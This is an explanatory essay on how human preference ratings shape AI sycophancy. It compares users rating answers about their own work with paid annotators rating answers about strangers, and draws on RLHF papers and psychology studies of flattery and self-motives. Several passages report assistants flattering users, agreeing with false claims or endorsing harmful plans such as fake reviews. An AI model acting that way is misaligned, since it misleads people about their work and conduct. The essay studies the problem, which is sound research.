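# Rating AI answers about oneself and about others in human preference data

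## Who rates AI answers and whom the answers concern

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models (programs that generate text) that developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. In part of this training, people read the model's answers and choose the one they like better, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer uses the results to adjust the model. Researchers call the records of these judgments preference data. Developers also use them to evaluate a model, for instance when deciding whether a new version is ready for release.

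Hired annotators and deployed users supply the ratings. A hired annotator is paid to rate answers under the developer's instructions, usually answers to prompts (the messages people send to an assistant) that someone else wrote. A deployed user uses a released assistant for their own purposes and can choose whether to rate its answers, which are often about the user's own essay, opinion or quarrel. If people judge praise of themselves differently from praise of strangers, the two groups will reward different answers, and an assistant trained on one group's ratings will behave differently from one trained on the other's.

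Suppose a beginner has written a weak short story and asks an assistant for an opinion. The assistant produces two answers. In the candid one, it says that the sentences are clear but nothing is at stake until the last page, and suggests cutting the opening. In the flattering one, it calls the beginner a rare new voice and recommends sending the story to magazines. When the beginner picks one of the answers, that is a first-person rating, because the answers concern the beginner's own work. When a paid stranger sees the same prompt, story and answers and picks one, that is a third-party rating.

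### From a choice to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them prompts, each with four to nine answers to rank. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

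The comparisons then served as training data for a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, with a wider gap where a preference is more likely. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much.

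That last stage needs no human readers, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,144 customer prompts without human labels. The annotators' preferences therefore affect the answers given to people they have never met. If enough annotators prefer flattering feedback on stories, the reward model can favour flattering feedback on a story none of them has seen. In this design, the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, with no separate input for who made the choice or whether the answer concerned that person, so the beginner's rating and the stranger's would enter training in the same form.

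Ratings from users can also be used in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company combines several reward signals with different weights, and that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew, added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Thumbs feedback carries less information than a ranking because users judge a single answer with no alternative beside it, and only if they choose to. Some ratings come from AI systems. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model for Claude 2 learned from human judgments of helpfulness and from another AI system's judgments of harmlessness.

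### Three forms of flattery

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something out of them, according to dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). AI researchers have kept the idea of flattery but mostly dropped the motive of personal gain. Sharma and colleagues use the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) uses it for output adapted to please users even when it is flawed or incorrect. Sycophancy, then, is an assistant's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

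Under this definition, an answer is sycophantic only if accuracy or judgment suffers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the beginner had written a good story, an answer calling it good would be correct.

The first form is praise that overrates a person's work or traits. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) sorts it by target: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). The paper measures excess as the praise an answer contains minus the praise the situation warrants, counting any shortfall as zero. A contribution warrants more praise the better it is compared with what one would expect from that person, so enthusiasm over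 a correct sum suits a five-year-old but not an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses contained sycophantic praise, compared with 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Those rates come from invented users on a chosen set of tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often sycophantic praise occurs in everyday use.

People also disagree about when praise becomes excessive. Two veteran schoolteachers, given only a definition of praise, labelled the responses with an agreement of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. How much encouragement is fair also depends on the writer's expected ability, so a paid stranger who doesn't know that a story's writer is a beginner may misjudge it.

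Assistants can judge a text differently depending on whose it is. Sharma and colleagues asked five then-current assistants for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again about the same texts with an added line saying, for example, that the user wrote the text or really liked it. The feedback often became more positive.

Agreement means siding with a person's beliefs. For example, the beginner might say that magazine editors love a dream ending, and the assistant might agree. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a response as agreement only if the model repeats a user's false claim despite answering correctly when the question is neutral.

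Endorsement is approval of a person's conduct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists endorsing users' actions in personal conflicts among the ways researchers have defined sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months, and who plans to open multiple accounts to destroy the landlord's online ratings. The sycophantic reply reasonably expresses sympathy, but it also goes along with the fake reviews. In the beginner's case, endorsement would be telling them that resigning from their job next week to write full time is brave.

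The three forms can occur separately. As Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a model can contradict a user while praising them lavishly, or agree without praising them at all. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead classifies cases by what the model aligns itself with, how it does so and how much harm may follow. Sorting by work, belief and conduct is useful here because a rater can have a personal stake in only one of them.

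### Three motives concerning the self

The content of an answer is separate from what a person wants to hear about themselves. Psychologists distinguish several motives behind that desire, three of which are relevant to ratings.

Self-enhancement is the motive to think well of oneself. A beginner with this motive would like the flattering answer because being called a rare new voice feels good, regardless of the story's quality.

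Self-verification is the motive to have what one already believes about oneself confirmed, even when that belief is unfavourable. A beginner who is sure of their talent would want the flattering answer for this reason too, but one who has long believed they cannot write might find that answer false or uncomfortable and choose the candid one.

Self-assessment is the motive to learn the truth about oneself. It gives the beginner a reason to prefer the answer that tells them more about how well they write, which is the candid one if their story is weak.

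A recorded choice does not show why the rater made it. The beginner may pick the flattering answer out of self-enhancement or self-verification, or because they cannot see what is wrong with the story. The paid stranger, who has no self-related motive, can also miss what is wrong with it.

### Who wrote the prompt, and whom the answer concerns

A rating is first-person when the answer is about the rater, regardless of who wrote the prompt. People who write their own prompts often ask about things other than themselves, so their ratings are not all first-person.

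| Case | Did the rater write the prompt? | Does the answer concern the rater? | Kind of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator judges feedback on a stranger's essay | No | No | Third-party |
| An annotator judges an answer to their own trivia question | Yes | No | Third-party |
| A user judges feedback on their own essay | Yes | Yes | First-person |
| A user judges feedback on a friend's essay | Yes | No | Third-party |
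| An annotator judges an answer about a political view that a stranger stated and the annotator shares | No | In part | Mixed |

Small changes can move a case from one row of the table to another. If an annotator asks for the capital of Australia, the answer has nothing to do with them. If they add that they are fairly sure it is Sydney, the answer is also about whether their belief is correct. The user who asks about a friend's essay did not write it, but they may care about the friend and want to give them good news. The table omits cases where the answer concerns someone who did not write the prompt. For example, one partner might ask the assistant who was right in last night's argument and show the other the reply. The other partner has a lot at stake, but only the first can rate the reply.

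Suppose a stranger's prompt argues for rent control and asks for comment, and the annotator shares that political view. An answer that sides with the stranger also sides with the annotator, who can feel vindicated or annoyed without having asked anything. This can happen because many people hold the same belief, whereas the short story has one author. Conduct falls between the two, since an annotator who once did what the stranger describes may read a verdict on the stranger as a verdict on themselves. Paid ratings therefore approximate an onlooker's view better when the answer praises a stranger's work than when it takes sides on a stranger's opinions.

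Actual data sets do not fit neatly into the two groups of raters either. InstructGPT's data comes closest to ratings by paid strangers. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train its reward model, customers wrote 26,584 and contractors wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that the contractors' reading might differ from the writer's intent. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the instructions asked which output the contractor would rather receive from an assistant helping with the task. Contractors could answer by imagining themselves in a customer's place, but the customer's situation would still not be their own.

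In Anthropic's early data, by contrast, hired annotators wrote the prompts themselves. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness part of the project, they could ask for any text-based help, including with editing documents or discussing plans and decisions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these workers as playing a simulated user. Workers can write their own prompts and still be simulating a user, because someone paid to hold a conversation may also make up the essay or decision they ask about, and they have little reason to be vain about an essay they invented for the task.

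Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often the user's own affairs come up. They sampled Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena (an open website where users compare answers and vote) and Community Alignment (a collection of choices by annotators in five countries), and kept the examples in which the user made at least one claim. The user's actions or outputs featured in 47.9% of these examples from Anthropic's data, 63.9% of those from Chatbot Arena and 69.4% of those from Community Alignment. The user's view of themselves featured in 13.3%, 9.8% and 37.0%, respectively.

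These figures need caution because they exclude every example without a claim and rely on labels assigned by a language model. The category of actions and outputs also combines plans and decisions with creative work, so it cannot separate endorsement from praise. In addition, the labels describe the user in the prompt, who may be a character the annotator made up. Still, the highest shares on both counts come from a collection made by annotators, so annotators can't be assumed to be third parties.

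Even in the short-story example, where the text and the answers are identical, the two raters differ in more than whose story it is. Unlike the beginner, the stranger is paid, has instructions and may have a queue of other items to rate. The beginner knows what the story was meant to do. Any of these differences could lead them to choose different answers, so a gap between user ratings and annotator ratings does not by itself show that flattery works better on the person flattered.

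## How recipients and onlookers judge the same praise

Testing whether praise works better on the person it flatters requires keeping the praise the same and changing only whom it concerns. Social psychologists were running such experiments decades before people began rating chatbots. In a typical experiment, some participants (the recipients) receive compliments while others (the onlookers) watch someone else receive them, and everyone then rates how likeable, sincere or competent the person giving the compliments seemed. The recipients correspond roughly to the beginner rating feedback on their own story, and the onlookers to the paid stranger rating the same feedback.

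Much of this research concerns ingratiation, which means behaving in a particular way in order to be liked. Tactics include flattery and doing favours. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* makes motive part of the definition. For example, helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation rather than ordinary help if you do it because you want to borrow the friend's car later. Onlookers who watch one person praise another can therefore look for what the flatterer wants.

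### Why recipients are kinder to a flatterer

In an early study, *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*, Jones, Stires and colleagues (1968) collected judgments of an ingratiator from both recipients and onlookers. Edward Jones also proposed an explanation for why recipients don't see through flattery, which he called the "autistic conspiracy". As Vonk retells it, the flatterer wants something, the recipient is happy to hear good things about themselves, and both come away pleased, so neither has much reason to examine the exchange. An onlooker gains nothing from it and can be more critical. Vonk reports that onlookers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while recipients are less suspicious and usually end up liking the ingratiator.

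Vonk published her own experiments in 2002 as *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. Her participants were college students, and according to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, they generally liked their admirers whether or not they thought the compliments were true. This suggests that flattery can work because people enjoy it, even when they don't believe it. Vonk gave Reuters Health the same explanation, saying that flattery feels good even to people who know it may not be accurate. If ratings of AI answers work the same way, the beginner could suspect that "a rare new voice" is overblown and still prefer the answer that includes it.

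Later researchers read Vonk's results as showing that recipients and onlookers judge flattery differently. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, cite Vonk's results for the claim that onlookers attribute cynical motives to flatterers more readily than recipients do, because onlookers get no psychological benefit from the flattery. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, cite the same results for the claim that onlookers rate the flatterer less favourably, and add that Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found the same in sales encounters.

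Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The size of the effect varied with whether the person judging was the target of the ingratiation or only an observer. It also varied with other factors, including the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the ingratiator was dealing with a superior, a subordinate or an equal. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly larger one on liking. In preference data, raters choose the better answer, which sounds more like evaluating performance. But a user who presses thumbs-up may be expressing something closer to liking, so it is hard to say which effect is the better guide.

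### What the gap looks like in job interviews

Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, measured the difference in one setting. Impression management is everything people do to control how others see them. Self-focused tactics, such as self-promotion, present the candidate as competent. Other-focused tactics are aimed at the interviewer. They include giving compliments and agreeing with the interviewer's opinions, which correspond to two of the three forms of flattery in AI answers.

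The meta-analysis covers 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015. In some of the interview studies, the interviewer who was the target of these tactics rated the candidate, and in others an onlooker did. The table gives the correlation between a candidate's use of the tactics and their rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Candidate's tactics | Rated by the interviewer | Rated by an onlooker |
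|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35), 23 samples | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29), 8 samples |
| Self-focused | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40), 15 samples | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.46), 4 samples |
| Other-focused | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33), 8 samples | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13), 4 samples |

Impression management correlated more than twice as strongly with ratings when its target gave them. But the evidence on onlookers is thin. It comes from eight samples totaling 943 people, and only four of those samples, with 396 people, concern other-focused tactics. The intervals for the two kinds of rater also overlap in every row. Peck and Levashina report that the overall correlation was significant for interviewers but not for onlookers, which does not establish that the two correlations differ. If the two groups of studies are independent, the gap of 0.16 is about 1.6 standard errors, less than the roughly two that researchers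 conventionally require.

Candidates who used other-focused tactics on someone else did slightly better with onlookers too, since the onlookers' interval for those tactics lies wholly above zero. The figures in the table include a correction for unreliable measurement. Without it, the correlations for other-focused tactics are 0.15 and 0.08, so the gap between the two kinds of rater is smaller.

The gap between interviewers' and onlookers' judgments is at least as large for self-focused tactics such as boasting (0.17) as for other-focused tactics such as compliments (0.12). If the pleasure of being flattered explained the whole gap, the two groups should agree about boasting, which doesn't flatter the interviewer. The comparison is rough because there are so few samples, but it suggests that something about the interviewer's position matters apart from that pleasure.

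Peck and Levashina propose that mental load explains the gap between interviewers and onlookers. An interviewer has to ask questions, keep the conversation going and form a judgment all at once, which makes it hard to separate a candidate's charm from their qualifications. An onlooker only has to watch and rate. Before running the analysis, Peck and Levashina had also set out the opposite prediction, that an interviewer who listens actively is more engaged and so might be better at spotting a performance and discounting it. The results fit the mental-load explanation better, but none of the comparisons varied how busy the interviewer was, so it remains an interpretation.

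The two explanations predict different AI ratings. Self-enhancement would make the beginner rate the flattering answer more generously than the stranger does. Mental load doesn't predict this, because the beginner isn't conducting an interview and can reread the feedback at leisure, while the paid stranger may be in a hurry. If mental load makes raters favor flattery, it could sway the stranger more than the beginner.

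It is also unclear whether the interviewers' ratings are worse. Peck and Levashina leave open whether impression management contaminates a rating or belongs in it, since charm may be part of the job. If it is contamination, they suggest having one person ask the questions and another do the rating. Similarly, when an AI answer encourages a beginner, the encouragement may contaminate the rating or be part of what makes the answer good.

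### What a personal stake does to judgment

The results from Vonk's students and from the interviewers don't isolate the effect of having a stake, because the people with a stake were also the ones talking to the flatterer. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, came closer by removing the flatterer. They told 32 Cornell undergraduates that they would take part in a role-play about therapy. The students drew cards that assigned 16 of them to play the therapist and 16 to watch.

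While they waited, all of them read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, was the youngest in her family, and had good grades, among other things. They rated how much each of six attributes had contributed to her success, then said which of the six they had themselves. The future therapists rated the attributes they shared with Beth as more important than the ones they lacked, by 0.47 on a standardized scale. The onlookers showed no significant difference (−0.14). Unlike the interview studies, this experiment directly tested whether the two groups differed, and they did.

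Expecting to perform was enough to shift the students' idea of a good therapist towards people like themselves, even though nobody had praised anyone and the students had had a stake for only a few minutes. A writer who has worked on a story for a year has a much larger stake, and would probably favour standards that make the story look good. But this was one small experiment on one role, and rating the causes of Beth's success is quite different from rating feedback.

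The paper's other two experiments suggest that onlookers are not always neutral. In one, 20 students took a test that the experimenters had made either easy or very hard, and then judged descriptions of strangers on qualities such as leadership and creativity. Students who had just failed rated strangers with traits like their own more favourably than strangers with different traits, while students who had just succeeded showed no such preference. The students' self-esteem affected their judgments even though they were judging other people. Similarly, an annotator who has had a bad morning may not judge an answer neutrally if they see something of themselves in a stranger's prompt.

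Dunning and colleagues connect their findings to people's tendency to accept welcome information easily and pick apart unwelcome information, for which they cite Ditto and Lopez (1992). In the short story example, this tendency would lead the beginner to look for mistakes in the candid answer and readily accept the flattering one. A stranger's self-regard would give them no reason to hold the two answers to different standards.

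Some evidence links people's enjoyment of flattery to their self-esteem at the time. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes an experiment in which 55 students received effusive direct mail from a shop. The students rated the shop more highly afterwards, even though the mailing was plainly meant to win their custom, and the effect persisted a few days later. It was stronger among students who engaged in self-criticism and weaker among those who practised self-affirmation. This fits self-enhancement, since people whose self-esteem needs support should value flattery more. The experiment also shows that flattery can work in a mass mailing, without a charming person to deliver it.

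### Suspicion, envy and goodwill among onlookers

Recipients have a reason to like a flatterer, and onlookers may have reasons to dislike one, not all of which come from seeing the situation more clearly.

Onlookers can be suspicious of flattery. Rogers and colleagues ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with a total of 4,612 participants, on how people see leaders who reward flatterers. According to the *Supplemental Materials for Too Naïve to Lead*, participants in the first study imagined being at an academic conference and watching a job-seeking PhD student speak favourably of a senior academic's papers. Across the studies, onlookers often concluded that leaders who did favours for flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery, and so thought them less competent. They were less consistent about whether such leaders were warm, and newcomers could take the favour as a sign of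 generosity.

The suspicious onlookers in these studies had reason for their suspicion. The student on the job market has an obvious interest in pleasing the professor, and Vonk notes that upward flattery is especially easy to recognize because the flatterer depends on the person they are flattering. Onlookers may also lose out if the boss gives a colleague a favour, so their disapproval is partly a judgment about fairness. A paid stranger reading feedback on a short story has little reason to make that judgment. The studies also asked mainly about the leader who accepted the flattery, so they are better evidence that onlookers distrust the exchange than that onlookers rate the compliment lower than its recipient would.

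Another reason is envy. *Observing flattery* (Chan and Sengupta, 2013) examined reactions to compliments that seem sincere. In four experiments, summarized by HKUST (2016), participants responded to a scene in which a shop assistant flatters another customer on her dress sense. Their immediate reaction to the shop assistant was negative because they compared themselves with the customer and felt envious, though their attitude could be positive when they thought about it. Chan and Sengupta also found that this envy can lead onlookers to behave as the flatterer would like, so a bad first impression may not hurt the seller.

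If annotators react in the same way, a low rating for a flattering answer might reflect envy as much as good judgment, and annotators who rate quickly would show more of that envy. But envy depends on comparing oneself with the person praised. An annotator with an unpublished novel may be more likely to make that comparison with a praised novelist than someone who has never tried to write fiction.

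Onlookers don't always react badly. Cavazza and Guidetti had students read a speech by a fictitious politician who complimented the audience. In their second experiment, the audience was either university students, like the participants, or farmers. The analysis included the 134 participants who remembered which audience it was. The compliment raised ratings of the politician by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when addressed to students and by 0.32 when addressed to farmers. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.046), but there was no sign that it depended on who was praised. Onlookers were also no more suspicious than recipients.

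Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that the recipients returned the politician's goodwill, while the onlookers took his kind words about others as a sign that he was kind. An annotator who reads an AI assistant's warm feedback on a stranger's story might similarly think well of the assistant for treating people nicely. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between recipients and onlookers, and praise for all students is much less personal than praise for one person's story. Still, the onlookers came to like the flatterer even though the experiment was set in politics, where people are quick to expect insincerity.

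### When the flatterer is a machine

A shop assistant flatters to make a sale, and a job candidate flatters to get a job. An AI assistant has no obvious favour to gain from the beginner it praises, so expectations that assume a flatterer has such a motive may not hold.

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) provides the best direct evidence on recipients. In its experiment, 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer than the generic feedback group did. Their responses resembled those of the sincere praise group, but with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference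 between praise and flattery.

*Sincere praise and flattery* did find such a difference using an animated face. Participants were happiest and liked the face most after sincere praise, followed by flattery and then the control condition. This suggests that recipients can care whether praise is earned and still prefer unearned praise to none. The difference in liking between sincere praise and flattery was smaller among people who scored higher on a measure of praise-seeking.

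Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argue that such reactions are automatic, and that people treat computers socially even when they think it unreasonable, and deny doing so. In one of their examples, people rated a computer more highly when that computer asked the questions than when a different one did, much as they would be polite to a person's face. The thumbs buttons sit under the assistant's own answer, so they might collect kinder ratings than a separate form would, even for answers that contain no flattery. Not everyone may react this way, as *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites a study by Johnson, Gardner and colleagues in which only participants with a lot of computer experience responded to flattery from a computer as people respond to flattery from each other.

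Self-enhancement should carry over to AI most easily, because it needs only a person and some praise, but onlookers' suspicion is less certain to carry over. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) identifies two features of sycophancy in research on human communication: it is a means to an end, and it is slavish. An assistant's flattery can be slavish without any visible end. Onlookers who recognize human flattery by looking for a motive may find none and not suspect the praise, unless they consider that the company wants the user to come back.

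The lack of a motive could make recipients less suspicious too. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that people often described flattering chatbots as fair and honest. If recipients and onlookers both become less suspicious, the gap between them could widen, narrow or stay the same. Fogg and Nass did not include onlookers, whose judgments might have helped show which happens.

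These experiments are also limited by their comparison conditions. Fogg and Nass compared flattery with generic feedback, and Cavazza and Guidetti compared it with a speech without a compliment. The beginner, however, is choosing between flattery and specific criticism that could improve the story. People who like a flattering computer better than a bland one may still choose criticism, such as advice to cut the opening, over flattery.

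## Which self-motives each kind of rater brings

Whether a person chooses criticism or flattery depends partly on what they want from feedback. Self-enhancement can affect this choice only when the answer concerns the rater. Self-verification can affect it only when the rater also has a self-view firm enough to compare with the answer, and self-assessment only when the rater has some doubt about themselves that the answer could reduce. A user who asks about their own story can meet any of these conditions, but an annotator who reads a stranger's story usually meets none, despite having beliefs and ambitions of their own.

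### Self-enhancement depends on whom the answer concerns

Researchers can test whether self-enhancement depends on information being about oneself by giving people similar information and varying whom it describes. Green Lab's *Mnemic Neglect* describes experiments in which participants read about behaviours and formed an impression of either themselves or an unknown person called Chris. Participants recalled fewer unfavourable behaviours that were central to the self-concept when the behaviours described themselves than when they described Chris. There was no such difference for unfavourable behaviours that were peripheral to the self-concept. The researchers used both hypothetical descriptions and feedback that participants believed came from a computerized personality test. *Mnemic Neglect* (2016) defines the effect more generally as poorer recall of feedback that threatens the self than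 of other feedback.

If the beginner cares about being a writer, they should find it harder than the stranger does to remember the complaint that nothing is at stake until the last page. The effect should be weaker for someone who wrote the story to win a bet. These experiments measured recall, not preference, and memory matters less when the answer is still on the screen. But they do show that people handle the same criticism differently when it is about them, and that the difference depends on how much the criticized trait matters to them.

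Self-enhancement requires little else. Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, argue that people like a favourable evaluation as soon as they recognize that it is favourable, before comparing it with what they believe about themselves. If so, self-enhancement can affect a rating even when a user presses thumbs-up a second after reading the answer.

Approval of a person's conduct can satisfy self-enhancement, just as praise of their work can. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic assistant, and attributed this partly to the value people place on seeing themselves as generous, honourable and morally upstanding. A beginner who is told that resigning next week is brave, for example, can enjoy thinking of themselves as brave. But the paper also points out that sycophantic answers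 affirm people's existing self-concept, which satisfies self-verification. Both motives favour the approving answer when a user already thinks well of their conduct.

An annotator recognizes "a rare new voice" as praise just as quickly as the beginner does. But the praise is about someone else, so it doesn't improve the annotator's opinion of themselves.

### Self-verification needs a settled view and some time

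Self-verification can make praise unwelcome, but it takes an extra mental step. Ashokkumar and Swann explain that a person must first notice whether an evaluation is positive or negative and then compare it with their view of themselves. People with a low view of themselves may like praise until they make the comparison.

Ashokkumar and Swann describe experiments that support this order. In one, participants thought aloud while choosing whether to meet someone who had evaluated them favourably or someone who had done so unfavourably. Those with negative self-views were drawn to the favourable evaluator at first but tended to choose the critic in the end. One said the praise sounded good but the critic seemed to know more about them. In follow-up experiments, participants who had to choose quickly, or rehearse a phone number while choosing, picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought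 of themselves.

The self-view also has to be firm. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, cite several studies in which people sought confirmation mostly of the self-views they were certain about. They give two reasons for wanting an unfavourable view confirmed. People who know what they are like can better predict what will happen to them, and people whom others overrate may face demands they can't meet. A beginning writer might fear such demands if the assistant's praise led friends to expect a novel.

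A person's view of the particular attribute matters more than their general self-esteem, and the two can differ. Someone can be confident in general and still be sure they write badly. When Swann and colleagues surveyed 486 undergraduates about their intellect, sporting skill, looks, artistic ability and social skills, 80% of those with very low self-esteem saw at least one strength in themselves, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem saw at least one weakness.

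The 43 women in the paper's first main experiment thought they were testing a computer program that analysed personalities. They ranked the five attributes by how much they wanted the computer's feedback on each. Then, for each attribute, they picked two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three of the six invited praise and three invited criticism. One of the sports questions, for example, was about the woman's greatest asset, and another was about her largest problem.

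In the reported results, the women preferred to hear about their strengths, with 50% putting their best attribute first and only 5% putting their worst first. But they wanted mostly criticism about their worst attribute, choosing an average of 1.25 critical questions and 0.75 favourable ones. For their best attribute, they chose an average of 1.30 favourable questions and 0.70 critical ones.

An assistant's users also choose what to ask about. If they choose as these women did, they will mostly ask about things they believe they do well, where praise both pleases them and confirms what they already believe. But many people also use an assistant for help with things they do badly, so the experiment may not predict well what users ask about.

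The women also chose feedback before seeing it, whereas a user rates an answer they have already read. Swann and colleagues note that people with negative self-views seek unfavourable feedback but feel just as bad as anyone else when they get it. Ashokkumar and Swann cite evidence that people report liking positive feedback more even when it seems too positive. Self-verification should be easier to detect in comparisons than in thumbs feedback, because a thumbs-down might reflect how bad the criticism felt, while a considered choice between two answers might reflect which one seemed right.

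How people respond to praise also depends on their relationship with the person giving it. Ashokkumar and Swann summarize studies of couples in which married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them, while people who were dating preferred partners who thought highly of them, whatever their self-view. They suggest that people who are dating want above all to keep the relationship going. A user has no need to win over an assistant, so if this explanation is right, self-verification could appear early. But a user who asks one question and leaves may care too little about what the assistant thinks of them to seek self-verification.

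The annotator has no settled opinion of the stranger's talent, let alone one they have relied on for years to predict their own life. They can still judge whether the candid answer is correct, but it doesn't confirm anything they believe about themselves.

### Self-assessment needs doubt and an informative answer

A person who is already certain how well they write has nothing to learn about it from feedback. Self-assessment therefore requires some uncertainty about oneself. It also requires feedback that would differ depending on the truth, a property psychologists call diagnosticity.

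*Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks* tested whether people choose tasks to learn about their own ability. If people mainly want the best balance between likely success and meaningful success, they should choose tasks of middling difficulty. If they mainly want to learn about their ability, they should choose whichever task reveals more about it, even if that task is easy or hard. The choices of 120 male undergraduates strongly supported the learning explanation.

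Flattery makes praise less diagnostic, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a beginner thinks their story is equally likely to be good or weak, and asks for feedback from an assistant that praises 95% of good stories and 90% of weak ones. If the assistant praises the story, the beginner's estimate of the chance that it is good should rise to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the assistant instead praised 80% of good stories and 20% of weak ones, its praise should raise the estimate to 80%.

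A beginner who wants to know the truth has good reason to prefer the second assistant. But they rate one answer at a time and can't tell from a single compliment how often the assistant gives it, so they need experience with the assistant to discount the praise. Some users reach that point. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes a user's comment that feedback becomes meaningless if ChatGPT will validate any position.

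People's willingness to hear negative feedback also depends on whether they can bear it. *Reconciling Competing Motives in Self-Evaluation* (Trope and Neter, 1994) reports experiments in which past success made participants more interested in negative feedback on something unrelated, as did a good mood. When participants had to receive new feedback, the worse they expected it to be, the longer they spent reading about their past success, as if preparing themselves. When they could refuse the feedback, reading time also rose as their expectations worsened, but it fell when they expected very bad news, perhaps because they planned to refuse it.

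Trope and Pomerantz (1998), in *Resolving Conflicts Among Self-Evaluative Motives*, offered people feedback on their strengths or weaknesses for reaching various life or work goals. The more a goal mattered to them, the more they wanted both kinds of feedback. After people failed an unrelated task, a goal's importance was more likely to increase their interest in strengths than in weaknesses. After they succeeded, it increased their interest in weaknesses at least as much as in strengths. A beginner whose story a magazine has just rejected should therefore be more tempted by a flattering answer than one who has just sold a story.

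A personal stake increases people's interest in the truth as well as in praise, so it is harder to predict how users will rate flattery than self-enhancement alone would suggest. The annotator may want to know whether the story is any good to do the job properly, but that is curiosity about the story, not self-assessment.

### Why users should reward praise more

These conditions support an argument that users' ratings favour praise more than annotators' ratings do:

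1. Self-motives act only on information that bears on the rater.
2. Answers that users rate often carry such information, and answers that annotators rate rarely do.
3. When self-motives act, they favour praise more often than criticism.
4. No other difference between the two groups cancels the effect.

If all four premises are true, the beginner should rate the same compliment higher than the stranger does. The first premise is nearly true by definition, and the experiments with Chris support it.

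The second depends on how a developer collects ratings. It fits annotators who read customers' prompts better than annotators who write their own, since the prompts annotators write can be about their own affairs.

*Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process* (Sedikides, 1993) provides the most direct evidence for the third premise because it compared the three motives. Participants chose questions to ask themselves to judge whether they had certain traits. When the traits were central to their self-concept, they chose questions that were more diagnostic for positive traits than for negative ones, and they more readily confirmed having the positive traits. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement had the strongest influence, followed by self-verification. But the participants were questioning themselves, so the experiment did not test whether people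 disbelieve flattery from someone else.

An average can also hide differences between people. *Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011) used five samples to measure how strongly individuals hold each motive. *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice* (1985) found that people with little tendency to protect themselves preferred a test informative about both success and failure, whether their self-esteem was high or low. If the users who press a thumbs button have unusual motives, the third premise could hold for people in general but not for the ratings a developer receives.

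The fourth premise is the weakest, because annotators can favour or resist praise for reasons unrelated to being its target. They may feel goodwill towards a kind assistant or distrust a flattering one, and other reasons come from their own self-regard.

### What annotators have at stake

Annotators can have self-motives even when they rate answers written for strangers. An annotator who shares a stranger's view of rent control, for example, has a stake in whether the answer agrees with that view, but much less of a stake in whether it praises the stranger.

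Users and annotators both reward answers that agree with their own views. A user's view is the one in the prompt, but an annotator may hold the opposite view.

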